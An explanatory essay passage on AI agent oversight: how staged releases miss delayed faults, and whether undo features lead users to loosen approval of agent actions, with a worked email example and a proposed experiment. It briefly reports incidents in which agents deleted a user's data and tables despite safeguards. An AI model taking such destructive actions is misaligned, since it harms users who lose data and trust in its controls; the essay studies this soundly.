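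A staged release won't catch a delayed fault, however large the first group is, unless the company waits long enough or simulates the later date. Knight installed its new code in stages, beginning on July 27. But the exchange program that used the flag didn't start until August 1, so the error probably couldn't have appeared on the faulty server before then.

Releasing an update to one group first delays it for everyone else. CrowdStrike's updates help detect new kinds of attack, so customers who receive them later are exposed for longer. The first group also has to resemble the rest. If a company tests an agent's billing update only on its own employees, it won't learn what happens to customers with unusual contracts or old accounts.

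### Does an undo feature lead people to give agents more freedom?

Undo is partly meant to let agents act more freely, as when auto mode allows file edits without review. But users may also relax their control over actions that undo doesn't cover.

Suppose an agent makes 990 file edits and sends 10 emails a week, and 1% of each are harmful. The user reviews every action before approving it and catches half of the harmful ones, so about one harmful email gets out every 20 weeks. The user then gets a perfect undo feature for files, turns off all approval prompts and lets the agent send 100 emails a week. The bad edits no longer matter much, but the agent now sends about one harmful email a week, 20 times as many. The user could have kept most of the benefit by turning off the prompts only for file edits.

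The evidence that people behave this way is indirect. Ramadoss, in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day*, predicts that the most successful companies will give their agents "the most autonomy" while relying on strong recovery protections. Ramadoss is a product manager at Snowflake, which sells such protections, so the prediction is evidence of how companies market undo rather than how customers use it.

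In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users auto-approve actions more often. The data doesn't show whether this is because they are confident they can undo the agent's mistakes or because they have had more time to learn what it does well.

Individual cases suggest that people can overestimate their protection. After the deletion, Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." He had relied on Cursor's safeguards and his own project rules as well as backups. The customer whose tables disappeared wrote that Railway's article about PocketOS "arguably created the impression" of wider protection than the company provides, but didn't claim to have skipped backups because of the article.

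A randomized experiment would give a better answer. Researchers could give developers the same agent and tasks but tell only half of them that they could restore their files. They could then compare the permissions each group granted and how often the agent took harmful actions in simulated email, payment and database services that the restore feature didn't cover.
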